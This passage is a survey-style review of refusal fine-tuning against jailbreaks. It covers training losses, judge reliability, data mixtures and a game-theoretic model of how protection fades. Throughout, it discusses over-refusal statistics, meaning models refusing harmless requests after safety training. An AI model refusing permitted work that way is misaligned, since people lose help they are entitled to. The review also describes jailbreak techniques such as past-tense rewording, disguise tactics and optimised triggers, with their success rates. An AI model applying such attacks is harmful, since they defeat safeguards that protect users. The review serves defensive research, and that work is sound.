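# Fine-tuning language models on refusals to stop jailbreaks: overfitting and transfer to other tasks

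## What refusal fine-tuning is and how it is measured

Refusal fine-tuning trains a chat model to decline harmful requests. Developers start with a language model that already follows instructions and fine-tune it on harmful requests paired with refusals, usually mixing in harmless requests with helpful answers. They use it mainly against jailbreaks, which are prompts worded to make a model answer a harmful request it would refuse if asked plainly. How well the training generalizes is much less certain than whether it works on its own examples, because a model trained on a few thousand refusals may have learned something general about harm, or mostly the surface features of those requests.

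A language model does not refuse requests by default. Pretraining teaches it to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) in a very large body of text, and a first round of fine-tuning on instructions and answers turns it into an assistant that follows harmful instructions as well as harmless ones. *XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) tested one such assistant, a Mistral model with 7 billion parameters that its maker had deliberately left unmoderated, and it complied with even the most unsafe prompts in the test. Later training teaches the model to refuse. It generates a refusal such as "Sorry, I can't help with that" token by token, using the same weights it uses to write a recipe. Many products also run separate filters over prompts and replies, but refusal training changes only the model.

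No developer can list every rewording of every harmful request, so refusal fine-tuning depends on generalising from a few examples per harmful behaviour, as Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2024) point out in *Does Refusal Training in LLMs Generalize to the Past Tense?*

### The data and the losses

Each row of refusal data pairs a prompt with a target reply. In a mild example from *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (Xue, Qi and colleagues, 2026), a user wants help with a fake testimonial video in which actors pose as genuine customers, and the target reply declines. A disguised version of the row might set the same request inside a short story and keep the refusal as its target. The training mixture also includes harmless rows, which have real answers as their targets. WildJailbreak, a set of 262,000 rows released with *WildTeaming at Scale* (2024), contains plain and disguised harmful requests,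 and plain and disguised harmless ones that resemble them, such as a question about legitimate sites for copyright-free ebooks.

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) raises the probability of the target reply. Write $x$ for the prompt, $y_1, \dots, y_T$ for the tokens of the target and $\pi_\theta$ for the model with weights $\theta$. The loss is the sum of the negative log-probabilities of those tokens:

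$$L_{\text{SFT}} = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})$$

If the model gives the opening token "Sorry" a probability of 0.01, that token adds about 4.6 to the loss, whereas at 0.9 it adds about 0.1. One update adjusts the weights slightly to lower the total loss. This makes each target token slightly more likely after that prompt and the alternatives slightly less likely. The adjustment is strongest for target tokens to which the model had assigned a low probability.

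The loss formula has no term for harm, so it would have the same form if the training examples paired gardening questions with refusals. Because the model uses the same weights for every prompt, the update also changes replies to prompts that were not in the batch. The loss does not specify which replies change or by how much.

For a mixture of harmful and harmless rows, Xue and colleagues write the objective as

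$$L = \alpha \sum_{\text{harmful}} \ell(x_h, y_r) + (1-\alpha) \sum_{\text{harmless}} \ell(x_b, y_a)$$

where $\ell$ is the loss on one row, $y_r$ a refusal, $y_a$ a helpful answer and $\alpha$ a number between 0 and 1. A larger $\alpha$ puts more weight on refusing and less on ordinary helpfulness.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) needs two replies per prompt, a preferred one $y_w$ and a rejected one $y_l$. For a harmful request the refusal is the preferred reply and the harmful answer the rejected one; for a harmless request developers can swap the roles. The loss is

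$$L_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right)$$

Here $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen copy of the model from before this training, and $\beta$ sets how strongly the training penalizes moving away from that copy.

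The formula derives from reinforcement learning from human feedback, an older method in which developers first fit a reward model to human preferences and then train the language model to score well on it without straying far from $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) explains how the reward model can be removed. For any reward $r$, the best achievable model is proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\exp(r(x,y)/\beta)$. Solving for $r$ expresses the reward through the model's own probabilities, plus a term that depends only on the prompt. That term cancels when one compares two replies to the same prompt, which leaves the loss above. The method, introduced in *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), therefore needs no reinforcement learning. That paper left open how well a model trained this way generalises outside its training distribution, compared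 with one trained on an explicit reward.

Unlike SFT, DPO also lowers the probability of a specific bad reply. At the start, the trained model and its frozen copy are identical, so the loss is $\log 2$, about 0.69, on every row. The loss falls as the gap between the two replies widens, and rows with a wide gap soon contribute very little. Because the loss depends only on this gap, the refusal can become less probable during training, provided the harmful answer's probability falls faster.

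LoRA (low-rank adaptation) freezes the original weights and trains small matrices whose product it adds to them. It needs much less memory than full fine-tuning and works with either loss.

### How researchers score the replies

Attack success rate is the share of harmful requests, under a given attack, that the model answers harmfully. Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *HarmBench*, write it for $N$ test prompts $x_i$ that aim at a behaviour $y$ as

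$$\text{ASR} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} c(f(x_i), y)$$

where $f(x_i)$ is the model's reply and $c$ is a classifier that returns 1 if the reply carries out the behaviour and 0 if not. Refusal rate is the share of replies that decline. A high refusal rate is good on harmful prompts. On harmless ones it measures over-refusal, which Cui, Chiang and colleagues (2024), in *OR-Bench*, define as refusing to give a helpful response when a safe and plausible one exists.

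The measured attack success rate depends heavily on the number of attempts allowed. Andriushchenko and Flammarion reworded each harmful request up to 20 times and counted a success if any attempt got a harmful answer. The success rate against GPT-4o was 57% after one attempt and 88% after 20.

Four test sets recur in this literature:

- HarmBench has 510 harmful behaviours, 400 of them text-only, and its rules forbid developers to tune on the 410 in its test split.
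- WildJailbreak's test portion has 2,000 disguised harmful prompts and 250 disguised harmless ones.
- XSTest has 250 harmless one-sentence questions that sound dangerous ("Where can I buy a can of coke?") and 200 unsafe counterparts.
- OR-Bench has 80,000 automatically generated harmless prompts that models tend to refuse, a subset of about 1,000 hard ones, and 600 toxic prompts as a check on models that accept everything.

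The simplest way to label replies as refusals is to search for phrases such as "I cannot". This works well for plain refusals of harmless prompts. Cui and colleagues compared it with GPT-4's labels on samples from two models and found differences of 2.4% and 1.2%. Phrase matching is much less reliable for detecting jailbreaks, because a reply without such a phrase may still contain nothing harmful. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) checked a phrase rule against the majority vote of three experts and found a false positive rate of 23%. Mazeika and colleagues found that changing how many tokens the model generates could shift phrase-based jailbreak success rates by up to 30%.

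Most studies use a judge model, a second language model that reads the original request and the reply and labels the reply. Judges disagree, even on the same attacks. When Andriushchenko and Flammarion tested GPT-4o with harmful requests reworded in the past tense, they measured an attack success rate of 88% with a GPT-4 judge, 65% with a Llama 3 judge and 73% with a rule that checks for set phrases.

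Some judge models fail to recognize successful jailbreaks. In *The Missing Compliance Class*, Bin Safi (2026) had eight judge models label the same 900 replies to disguised requests as refusal, evasion, compliance or gibberish. The share labeled compliance ranged from 1.0% to 24.8% across judges, while the share labeled anything other than refusal varied proportionally less, from 38.4% to 61.4%. Small judges tended to label harmful answers as evasion, especially when the answers were presented as fiction or history. On a second set of 900 replies, one of them found no compliance but still agreed with the reference judge 78% of the time, because most replies were obvious refusals. The reference judge was also a model, so these figures measure disagreement more than error. But on a sample from the first set, human annotators put compliance at 27.1%, compared with the reference judge's 16.5%,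 which suggests that the undercounting is real.

False alarms inflate the rate in other settings. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) collected human labels for 6,642 replies to attacks, and on a balanced selection of harmful and harmless ones, the judges it tested did little better than chance. People labelled only replies that a first judge had already flagged as harmful, so the result doesn't cover the easy cases, especially plain refusals. The problem is still serious for attacks that sample thousands of replies and stop at the first one a judge flags, since a false alarm is likely with enough samples. The paper proposes multiplying the reported rate by the judge's precision, the share of flagged replies that are truly harmful. For example, a reported rate of 60% with a precision of one half becomes 30%.

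Even when people label the replies, the measured refusal rate depends on how refusal is defined. Röttger and colleagues read every reply by hand and found that Llama 2 with its original system prompt fully refused 38% of XSTest's harmless questions and partly refused another 21.6%, for instance by objecting to a question and then answering it. Counting partial refusals raises the over-refusal rate from 38% to nearly 60%.

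Comparing a model before and after refusal training with the same judge is usually more reliable than comparing results across papers. Even the same-judge comparison can mislead, because the training changes the style of the model's replies, and style affects judges' scores.

### Kinds of overfitting and kinds of transfer

A model overfits when it learns features specific to its training examples and so performs worse on new ones. A model can overfit to refusal data in several ways, and each needs its own test.

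A model can overfit to the wording of the training attacks. It then refuses requests set in a short story because the stories in its training data were paired with refusals, but answers the same requests in another form. Wang, Garcia Bourrée and colleagues (2026) found in *The Evaluation Game* that refusals were closely tied to a test prompt's distance from the training prompts.

A fine-tuned model can also overfit to refusing, so that it refuses harmless requests. Röttger and colleagues attribute this to "lexical overfitting", an excessive sensitivity to particular words. Attack success rates cannot detect the problem, because a model that refused every prompt would score zero, the best possible result.

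Overfitting to a public benchmark is harder for outsiders to detect. Wang and colleagues argue that a single evaluation on a fixed, public set of prompts cannot distinguish a genuine fix from a memorised patch, because the developer may have trained on those prompts or similar ones. Something similar may explain a result from Andriushchenko and Flammarion. Attack strings already known at the time succeeded on 47% of requests against GPT-3.5 Turbo but only 1% against the newer GPT-4o. Under the same judge, their own past-tense attack succeeded on 47% of requests against the older model and 65% against the newer one. They interpret this as known attacks being patched while new ones still work. However, the strings had been optimised on a third model and may have transferred less well to GPT-4o.

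Transfer, the opposite of overfitting, is a gain on requests, attacks or tasks that were absent from the training data. Claims of transfer vary widely in strength. Transfer to new harmful topics means that a model trained on refusals about fraud, for example, also refuses requests about harassment. Transfer to new attack families means that training on role-play attacks also protects against requests reworded in another tense. A model can show one kind of transfer without the other, and a study's split between training and test data determines which kind it can detect. In one experiment, Andriushchenko and Flammarion fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on past-tense versions of 50 harmful behaviours and tested it on past-tense versions of 50 others. Because both sets used the past tense, the experiment could show transfer to new requests but not to new attack families.

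The third claim is that refusal training transfers to new kinds of task. A simple task here is one question answered by one text reply, like nearly every item in the four test sets above. A complex task has several turns, a long context or tool calls. Tool calls are structured outputs that a model uses to make software act, for instance to fetch a web page. Ordinary refusal data trains a model to begin its reply with a short refusal, and a model that does this reliably in chat may still issue the harmful tool call.

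### An invented example

Suppose a developer fine-tunes a model on jailbreaks that all use one disguise. In this made-up example, the model then refuses 98% of its training jailbreaks, 85% of new harmful requests in the same disguise, and 30% of harmful requests in a new disguise. It also refuses 12% of harmless requests, up from 3% before fine-tuning.

The 98% score shows that the optimisation worked, but it is almost no evidence of protection against jailbreaks, because a model that had memorised its training examples could score the same.

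The 85% is evidence of transfer to new requests, and the 13-point drop is a rough measure of how much the model depended on the specific requests it was trained on. But the model may be refusing because the requests are harmful or because it has learned to refuse anything in that disguise. Testing it on harmless requests in the same disguise would distinguish these explanations, and WildJailbreak includes 250 disguised harmless prompts for this purpose. If the model also refused most of those, the 85% would be much weaker evidence that it had learned to recognize harmful requests.

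The 30% refusal rate on the new disguise shows that most of the protection was tied to the disguise used in training. Whether any of it transferred depends on the refusal rate on the new disguise before training, which the developer has left out. If that rate was 28%, the training added almost nothing, but if it was 5%, the training added 25 points, which is real transfer. A 30% refusal rate is also weaker protection than it looks, because an attacker can try again. If attempts were independent, the model would refuse three in a row with probability $0.3^3$, or under 3%. The true chance is probably higher, because real attempts on the same request are correlated.

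The rise from 3% to 12% means the model refuses nine more of every hundred harmless requests. That might be acceptable on a set like OR-Bench, which is built from prompts that models tend to refuse. It would be a very bad result on ordinary traffic, where harmless requests vastly outnumber harmful ones.

The 98% and the 85% both come from a disguise the developer chose, and an attacker can choose a different one. Neither figure counts the harmless questions that the model now refuses. If a developer published only these two figures, the model would appear to resist jailbreaks and generalise to new ones.

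## How much refusal data, and how varied

A few hundred refusals can greatly change how a model handles plainly worded harmful requests. Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues (2023) showed this in *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs*. They could find no open dataset of refusals, so they built their own. They added between 100 and 2,000 safety examples to 20,000 general instructions and answers from Alpaca, a public instruction dataset. Each safety example paired a malicious instruction with a reply from GPT-3.5 Turbo, usually a refusal. They then used LoRA to fine-tune three base models: LLaMA with 7 and 13 billion parameters, and Falcon with 7 billion.

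Without safety examples, the smaller LLaMA gave unsafe replies to 44 of the 50 malicious instructions the researchers checked by hand. A separate scoring model rated the replies as less harmful after only 100 safety examples, and much less harmful after 500 to 1,000 (roughly 2% to 5% of the mixture). General ability hardly changed, with the model scoring 77.2% on BoolQ, a set of yes/no reading questions, with no safety examples and 77.1% with 2,000. But with 2,000 examples, it responded too cautiously to more than half of 50 harmless questions from an early version of XSTest. Bianchi and colleagues tested only direct requests and expected expert attackers to find jailbreaks.

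Andriushchenko and Flammarion tested a very simple attack that rewords a harmful request in the past tense. Six of the eight chat models in their main test answered at most 1% of the direct requests. With up to 20 past-tense rewordings per request, the attack success rate was 27% for Llama-3 8B (run with a system prompt that encourages refusal), 74% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and 98% for R2D2 (trained against a different attack). OpenAI's first reasoning models did no better than the chat models, at 84% for o1-mini and 78% for o1-preview, though their harmful answers were often less specific. Future-tense rewordings worked less well, with a success rate of 25% for GPT-3.5 Turbo. The attack was also weaker on topics such as harassment and sexual content, and the researchers suggest this is because those requests contain telltale words that are often enough to make the model refuse.

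All these models date from 2024 or earlier, so the success rates are weak evidence about current products. The more lasting result is that a few hundred fine-tuning examples were enough to block one family of attacks. Andriushchenko and Flammarion fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on 394 past-tense rewordings, each paired with the same one-sentence refusal, and in the best runs the attack's success rate on new requests fell from 74% to zero.

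### What else is in the mixture

All four fine-tuning runs used the same 394 refusals and differed only in how many ordinary conversations the researchers added. The conversation counts below are calculated from the percentages, and the success rates come from the GPT-4 judge.

| Share of refusals in the mixture | Ordinary conversations (approx.) | Past-tense attack success | Over-refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
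| Original model | – | 74% | 3% |
| 2% | 19,300 | 24% | 6% |
| 5% | 7,500 | 0% | 22% |
| 10% | 3,500 | 2% | 32% |
| 30% | 900 | 0% | 61% |

The share of refusals in the fine-tuning data strongly affected over-refusal, even though the number of refusals stayed the same. Raising the share from 2% to 5% stopped the remaining successful attacks but more than tripled the over-refusal rate. The 2% mixture was arguably the best of the four. For comparison, Llama-3 8B, the most robust of the eight chat models, had a slightly higher attack success rate (27%) and refused 19% of the harmless requests, which covered the same topics as the harmful ones. Andriushchenko and Flammarion don't report over-refusal on harmless questions in the past tense, where a model that had simply learned to refuse the past tense would do worst.

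The WildJailbreak dataset from *WildTeaming at Scale* includes harmless examples that closely resemble its harmful ones. GPT-4 wrote 50,050 plain harmful requests in 13 risk categories, plus 50,050 plain harmless ones that share keywords or sensitive subjects with them. To disguise requests, the researchers collected about 5,700 distinct jailbreak tactics from real chat logs. They then had language models rewrite the harmful requests with two to seven randomly chosen tactics each, and filtered out rewrites that had drifted off topic or lost their harmful content. This produced 82,728 disguised harmful examples, each reusing the refusal written for the plain version. A similar procedure produced 78,706 disguised harmless examples with real answers. With both kinds of disguised example in the mixture, the disguise alone no longer predicts whether the model should refuse, whereas ordinary conversations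 only dilute the refusals.

The researchers trained the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 base model with SFT on 300,000 general instructions, with all refusals removed, plus 50,000 rows of each of the four kinds. They then repeated the training with some kinds left out. In the table, the first three result columns show attack success rates and the last shows over-refusal. The "outside jailbreaks" are human-written templates from a separate collection, Do Anything Now.

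| Safety rows in training | Plain harmful requests (HarmBench) | Outside jailbreaks | Disguised harmful requests (WildJailbreak) | Disguised harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.1% | 66.0% | 71.0% | 0.8% |
| All four kinds | 3.1% | 14.0% | 1.7% | 1.6% |
| Harmful only | 5.7% | 36.7% | 0.2% | 54.4% |
| Plain only | 1.9% | 43.7% | 57.5% | 1.2% |
| Disguised only | 20.8% | 16.0% | 2.5% | 2.8% |
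| Plain harmful only | 5.0% | 49.3% | 58.2% | 2.0% |
| Disguised harmful only | 32.1% | 44.3% | 1.0% | 54.8% |

Refusals of plain requests transferred poorly to disguised ones. A model whose only safety examples were plain requests answered fewer than 2% of plain harmful requests but 57.5% of disguised ones, compared with 71.0% for a model trained without safety examples. Training only on disguised safety examples transferred better, though incompletely, and cut the share of plain harmful requests answered from 59.1% to 20.8%.

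Leaving out the harmless training examples made the model refuse more than half of the disguised harmless requests. On XSTest, the plain over-refusal test, refusals of harmless questions rose only from 8.8% to 10.0%, so that test alone would have missed almost all of the effect.

The harmless rows, whose stated purpose is to limit over-refusal, also seem to have improved protection against outside jailbreaks. These jailbreaks succeeded 36.7% of the time when the model was trained on harmful rows alone, compared with 14.0% for the full mixture. The harmful-only mixture presumably had fewer rows in total, which could explain part of the difference. But the disguised-only mixture also left out two of the four kinds of rows, and outside jailbreaks succeeded only 16.0% of the time with it. A plausible explanation is that the model has to attend to the underlying request when harmful and harmless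 requests come in the same disguises.

The 1.7% success rate comes from test prompts produced by the same generator as the training data, so the 14.0% is probably a better guide to how the model would handle new attacks.

The quality of the replies also matters. When the researchers replaced WildJailbreak with existing public safety data, the model answered 66.0% of HarmBench's plain requests, more than when it was trained with no safety data. They suspect that poor replies were the cause. Much of the public data came from preference datasets, in which the preferred reply only has to be better than the alternative, and SFT trained the model to copy the preferred reply as if it were a good answer.

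### Thousands of examples and what they cost

Models released today have usually had safety training already, so the practical question is often how much more data it takes to improve them. Garcia-Gasulla, Tormos and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Safety Retrofitting Against Jailbreaking for LLMs*, tested this with DPO on four such models: Llama 3.1 with 8 and 70 billion parameters, and Qwen 2.5 with 7 and 72 billion.

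They built a dataset called Egida from 2,949 harmful requests in nine public sources, labelled the requests by hand with 27 fine-grained topics, and disguised them in 20 attack styles. That gave 61,830 prompts, including the plain versions. For the experiments they grouped the topics into nine broader ones and divided both topics and styles between training and testing:

- The training set covers violent crime, cybercrime, sexual content, hate and harassment, misinformation, and dangerous acts and self-harm, with 11 attack styles. One of these is the past tense.
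- The test set covers illegal weapons and substances, non-violent crime, and health, with the other nine styles.

The main test therefore measures transfer to new topics and new attack styles together, although one test style is related to two in the training set. All three are variants of ReNeLLM, an attack that nests a request inside a writing or coding task.

To make the DPO rows, Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues ran each model on the training prompts and kept the prompts that it answered unsafely. The unsafe answer became the rejected reply. The preferred reply was a safe answer that an unrelated model had written to the plain version of the request. Each model therefore trained on its own unsafe answers, which numbered between 2,153 and 6,410 depending on the model.

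After each model was trained on all its rows, attacks using the held-out topics and styles succeeded 10 to 30 percentage points less often. Most of the improvement came within the first 2,000 rows, except for the smaller Qwen model, which kept improving roughly in proportion to the amount of data. The researchers reported that the strongest attack style succeeded around 5% of the time after training. Success rates varied much more across attack styles than across topics, and the hardest style differed from model to model.

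How well the training worked depended more on model family than on size. Before training, the large models were clearly safer than the small ones. But after training on only 1,000 rows, the 8-billion-parameter Llama had a lower attack success rate than the 72-billion-parameter Qwen. The researchers found nothing in the two families' technical reports to explain this.

These rates depend on a judge model, Llama-Guard-3-8B. Five of the researchers labelled replies to 1,000 requests to check it. Excluding replies marked as uncertain, they agreed with the judge about 78% of the time, slightly more often than they agreed with each other. That is good enough to detect a drop of 30 points but somewhat unreliable for small differences between models.

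Training cost about $3 in computing for a small model and $20 for a large one. The main drawback was over-refusal, though three of the four models refused about as many harmless OR-Bench prompts as before. The 70-billion-parameter Llama, which was also the safest of the four, began refusing many more after about 2,000 rows, and its refusal rate passed 20% near 4,000 rows on both the full benchmark and its hard subset. The two large models used a learning rate ten times that of the small ones, but that alone can't explain the jump, because the large Qwen model's refusal rate stayed stable.

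They then trained two of the models on much larger sets of 10,000 to 100,000 rows, adding unlabelled prompts from other sources. With 50,000 rows, the small Llama model refused up to 35% of the harmless prompts in the full OR-Bench and 70% of those in the hard subset. The large Qwen model's refusal rate stayed flat even at 100,000 rows.

General performance also dropped in these larger runs. At 100,000 rows, the large Qwen model lost about 10% on standard benchmarks. The small Llama model held steady on those benchmarks but scored much lower on a test where it had to write out its answers. That test measures word overlap with a reference answer, so a change in style can lower the score even when the content is right. Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues conclude that performance drops at 10,000 rows or more, and that the threshold probably differs between models.

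The Egida paper advises dataset builders not to add safe data, which conflicts with the WildJailbreak results. The advice is based on a test that mixed general preference data, with no harmful requests in it, into the Egida rows at several proportions. Every mixture left the attack success rate higher than Egida alone did. But WildJailbreak's harmless rows are deliberate look-alikes of its harmful ones, not ordinary preference data. The test also measured only successful attacks, so it leaves out over-refusal, the problem harmless rows are usually there to prevent. The advice may be sound for a short round of DPO on a model that already behaves well, but the WildJailbreak ablations are strong evidence against it for SFT on a base model.

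Studies also differ widely in how much data they call sufficient. Bianchi and colleagues needed 500 to 1,000 examples, and Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues needed about 2,000. With WildJailbreak, 2,000 rows already helped a lot, but scoring above 95% took up to 60,000 rows alongside 150,000 general instructions. That score averages how often the model resists harmful requests and how often it answers harmless ones. The studies had very different goals. The smallest amount is enough to reduce harmful answers to plain requests. Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues were improving a model that its developer had already trained to refuse, while WildJailbreak was used to teach a base model to tell harmful requests from harmless ones, both plain and disguised.

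### More examples or more kinds of example

Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues also varied the number of topics (from one to six) and attack styles (from one to twelve) in the training data. More variety sometimes lowered the attack success rate, but not significantly, and the number of training examples had a stronger effect. They note that this contrasts with the earlier HarmBench work by Mazeika and colleagues.

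These experiments varied the number of categories in the training sets. Even the least varied sets contained many different requests, each with the model's own unsafe answer, so the result doesn't show that variety is unimportant.

Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024), in *Rapid Response*, ran an experiment that separates the number of rows from the number of distinct examples. They wanted to block a new jailbreak soon after first seeing it. They took one successful example of each of six attack strategies and had a language model write up to 1,000 variants per strategy, each in the style of the original but aimed at a different harmful request. They trained a defence on these and measured the attack success rate on new prompts, some using modified versions of the strategies.

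With no variants, the researchers' best defence let 12% of attacks through. With 1,000 variants per strategy, the rate fell to about 1.3%. In the run without variants, the researchers repeated the original examples until the dataset was just as large, so the improvement came from the variety of examples rather than the size of the dataset. Using a more capable model to write the variants helped much less. The attack success rate was about 40% lower with the strongest model than with the weakest, and it didn't fall steadily as the models became more capable.

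That defence was a separate classifier that screens prompts before they reach the chat model, so the result is only indirect evidence about refusal training, in which the chat model itself has to learn when to decline. Still, it shows that learning from a few attacks can work. With one observed example per strategy, the classifier reduced attack success by 99.6% on the original strategies and 93.6% on the modified ones, averaged over three chat models. The modifications were fairly mild, such as a different code for an attack that encodes the request, so the second figure measures transfer within an attack family.

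Another of their defences, in which a language model wrote text-matching rules from the same examples, overfitted to surface features. After one example, the rules also cut the success rate of the original attacks more than fifteenfold, but they lost much more of their effect on the modified versions than the classifier did.

Peng and colleagues report that the classifier only minimally increased refusals of harmless prompts. This is probably a bit optimistic, because the harmless prompts in training and testing both came from WildChat. They also point out that responding after the fact helps little if a single harmful answer can do serious damage.

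*AdaptiveGuard* (2025) applies the same idea to a screening model that keeps learning after deployment. It flags prompts that look unlike its training data and updates on them. In tests with ten jailbreak methods, it recognised 96% of the unfamiliar attacks and blocked all attacks after a median of two updates, twice as fast as LlamaGuard, a widely used screening model, under the same procedure. Without such updates, existing screening models blocked as few as 12% of attacks absent from their training data. Updating worsened performance on familiar prompts, where the F1 score (a combined measure of missed attacks and false alarms) was 85% for *AdaptiveGuard* and 80% for LlamaGuard.

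Variety in phrasing matters even for plain requests. Bianchi and colleagues converted their training examples from questions ("How do I...?") into instructions ("Write a guide to..."). Models trained on the original questions instead complied with unsafe instructions more often. Training on a half-and-half mixture was relatively safe, like training on instructions alone, so two phrasings of the same requests were enough in this case.

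Together, the experiments suggest that covering the basic contrasts, such as plain and disguised requests or questions and instructions, helps much more than adding a tenth or twelfth attack style. The number of distinct examples within each contrast also matters a lot. How far the protection extends beyond the training prompts is a separate problem.

### Supervised fine-tuning and preference optimisation

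The studies above use different training methods, which could matter as much as the data. Meade, Patel and Reddy (2025), in *Investigating Adversarial Trigger Transfer in Large Language Models*, compared models aligned by preference optimisation, such as DPO or reinforcement learning from human feedback, with models aligned by supervised fine-tuning alone. They attacked both with triggers, which are often nonsensical strings of tokens that a search algorithm optimises to make a model answer harmful requests.

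Some of the fine-tuned models looked almost as safe as the preference-optimised ones on plain harmful requests, including a Llama 2 model that the researchers had trained on the Safety-Tuned LLaMAs data. But after 100 steps of optimisation against each model, the triggers raised the attack success rate by at least 40 percentage points for the fine-tuned models, and not at all for Llama-2-7B-Chat or one of the Starling models, both preference-optimised. Triggers optimised on one fine-tuned model also worked on new harmful requests, including some from quite different domains such as hate speech.

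Preference optimisation may not be the cause of this, because the two groups of models differ in many other ways. Several of the preference-optimised models had also been tested extensively by people trying to break them, and their developers had far more data than a few thousand refusals. Preference optimisation could plausibly have contributed, since DPO also trains against specific harmful answers.

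In a controlled comparison, Meade and colleagues trained the same 1.3-billion-parameter model on the same public safety data, once with SFT and once with DPO. Triggers broke the DPO version as quickly as the SFT version and ended up with a similar success rate. This is the only direct test of DPO, and it found no advantage over SFT. The researchers suggest that the model may have been too small, or the data too limited, for DPO to work well, and they may be right.

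In another experiment, they fine-tuned the Llama 2 base model on replies from Llama-2-7B-Chat, which was trained from the same base model. The copy refused plain harmful requests almost as reliably as the original, but it wasn't as robust, and the triggers broke it within the first few optimisation steps. The experiment can't show which part of the original training made the difference, because the two models differ in both training data and method.

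The past-tense results are further reason to doubt that preference optimisation protects against jailbreaks in general. Most of the models Andriushchenko and Flammarion tested had gone through reinforcement learning from human feedback as well as SFT, and simple rewordings still worked on them. Meade and colleagues measured robustness against one type of optimised attack, and that robustness probably depends a good deal on how thoroughly the developers had trained and tested those particular models.

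## Why protection fades away from the training prompts

Adding refusal examples to the training data helps less if each example protects only against prompts very similar to its own. Wang and colleagues built a simple mathematical model of this idea in *The Evaluation Game*, then tested whether it matches the effects of fine-tuning on three chat models.

In the mathematical model, every prompt is a point in a space, and the distance between two points measures how different the prompts are. For real prompts the points are embeddings, lists of numbers computed from a language model's internal activity as it processes the text. Fine-tuning on one jailbreak protects against every prompt within some distance $\varepsilon$ of it, the generalisation range. The coverage of a training set $D$ is the union of the balls of radius $\varepsilon$ around its prompts:

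$$V_\varepsilon(D) = \bigcup_{s \in D} B(s, \varepsilon)$$

Here $B(s, \varepsilon)$ is the set of points closer than $\varepsilon$ to the training prompt $s$. The model refuses harmful prompts inside the coverage, and harmful prompts outside it work as jailbreaks.

Two players then take turns. An evaluator looks for jailbreaks, and a trainer fine-tunes the model to block them. In round $n$ the evaluator sends a batch of prompts $E_n$. The trainer sees all of them, adds them to the training set $D_n$, and can also add reworded copies before the next round. The miss ratio is the share of the new prompts that fall outside the coverage when the round begins:

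$$r_n = \frac{|E_n \setminus V_\varepsilon(D_n)|}{|E_n|}$$

The evaluator wins by keeping this ratio above an agreed level for an agreed number of rounds. Both players can only modify existing prompts, using a fixed set of transformations such as rephrasing a prompt as a direct question. This simplification is reasonable because many new jailbreaks recombine known tricks, but real attackers sometimes invent new tricks.

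### Five prompts on a circle

The paper's worked example places the prompts on a circle with a circumference of 1. The evaluator starts at 0 and can move a prompt by 1/5 of the circle, which gives five possible prompts. The evaluator sends them in order, one per round. The trainer can move a prompt by 1/3 or 2/3.

Measured in fifteenths, the evaluator's prompts are at 0, 3, 6, 9 and 12, and the trainer's moves are 5 or 10. The closest a trainer's copy gets to another of the evaluator's prompts is 1/15. If $\varepsilon$ is below 1/15 (about 0.067), the copies cover none of the evaluator's other prompts. The trainer then has to absorb all five prompts one at a time, and the miss ratio stays at 1 for five rounds before it drops to 0.

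With $\varepsilon = 0.08$, three rounds are enough:

- **Round 0.** The evaluator sends 0. The training set is empty, so the prompt gets through. The trainer adds it.
- **Round 1.** The evaluator sends 3/15, which also gets through. The trainer adds it and moves both prompts by 10/15, producing copies at 10/15 and 13/15. These are each 1/15 away from prompts the evaluator hasn't sent yet, at 9/15 and 12/15, so they cover them.
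- **Round 2.** The evaluator sends 6/15, the only prompt still uncovered. The trainer adds it.
- **Round 3.** The coverage now includes all five prompts, and the miss ratio is 0.

The trainer could have done even better and finished in two rounds, because a copy of the first prompt at 5/15, made in round 0, would have covered 6/15 in advance.

Increasing $\varepsilon$ from 0.06 to 0.08 makes each ball only a third wider, but it lets a well-chosen copy protect against one of the evaluator's future prompts, whereas no copy protects against any at 0.06. When $\varepsilon$ is above 2/15, the first prompt and its two copies cover all five prompts, so a trainer who can add both copies at once needs to see only one jailbreak.

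For $p$ evaluator prompts and $q$ trainer positions, the lower threshold is

$$\varepsilon^\star = \frac{\gcd(p, q)}{pq}$$

where gcd is the greatest common divisor. This makes the outcome very sensitive to how well the two players' transformations match. Suppose the evaluator has 100 prompts, $\varepsilon$ is tiny, and the trainer can add every possible copy in each round. If the trainer also has 100 positions, its copies land exactly on the evaluator's prompts, and it covers all of them after one round. With 99 positions it needs 100 rounds. In practical terms, generating reworded training examples helps a lot if the rewordings resemble what attackers do, and may otherwise add very little.

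The same setup shows why passing the next test can be poor evidence of safety. Both players again have 100 positions, but the trainer can make only one copy per round. After the first round, the trainer copies the first prompt onto the second, so the evaluator's next attempt fails. The miss ratio is already 0, although 98 of the 100 prompts would still get through. Covering all of them takes 50 rounds. An evaluator who sent prompts in a less predictable order would be much harder to satisfy this way.

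The circle helps explain why the range matters, but real prompts don't lie on a circle, so its thresholds aren't predictions about any real model. Wang and colleagues checked whether rewording a prompt resembles a fixed shift in embedding space. In an early layer of seven language models, rescaling an embedding and then shifting it predicted the embeddings of reworded prompts fairly well ($R^2$ between 0.81 and 0.90). Undoing a rewording also corresponded to roughly the opposite shift. But this broke down in last-token embeddings at the final layer, where at least one pair of opposite rewordings in four of the seven models gave shifts that pointed partly in the same direction.

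### Refusal rates at different distances

Wang and colleagues tested the more basic assumption that fine-tuning protects prompts near the training prompts better than distant ones. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 (8 billion parameters), Mistral (7 billion) and Qwen 2.5 (7 billion) on 47 disguised harmful prompts from WildJailbreak. They used LoRA with rank 1, the most restricted version, in which each added matrix is the product of one column and one row. Each model processed 1,600 examples, or about 34 passes through the 47 prompts.

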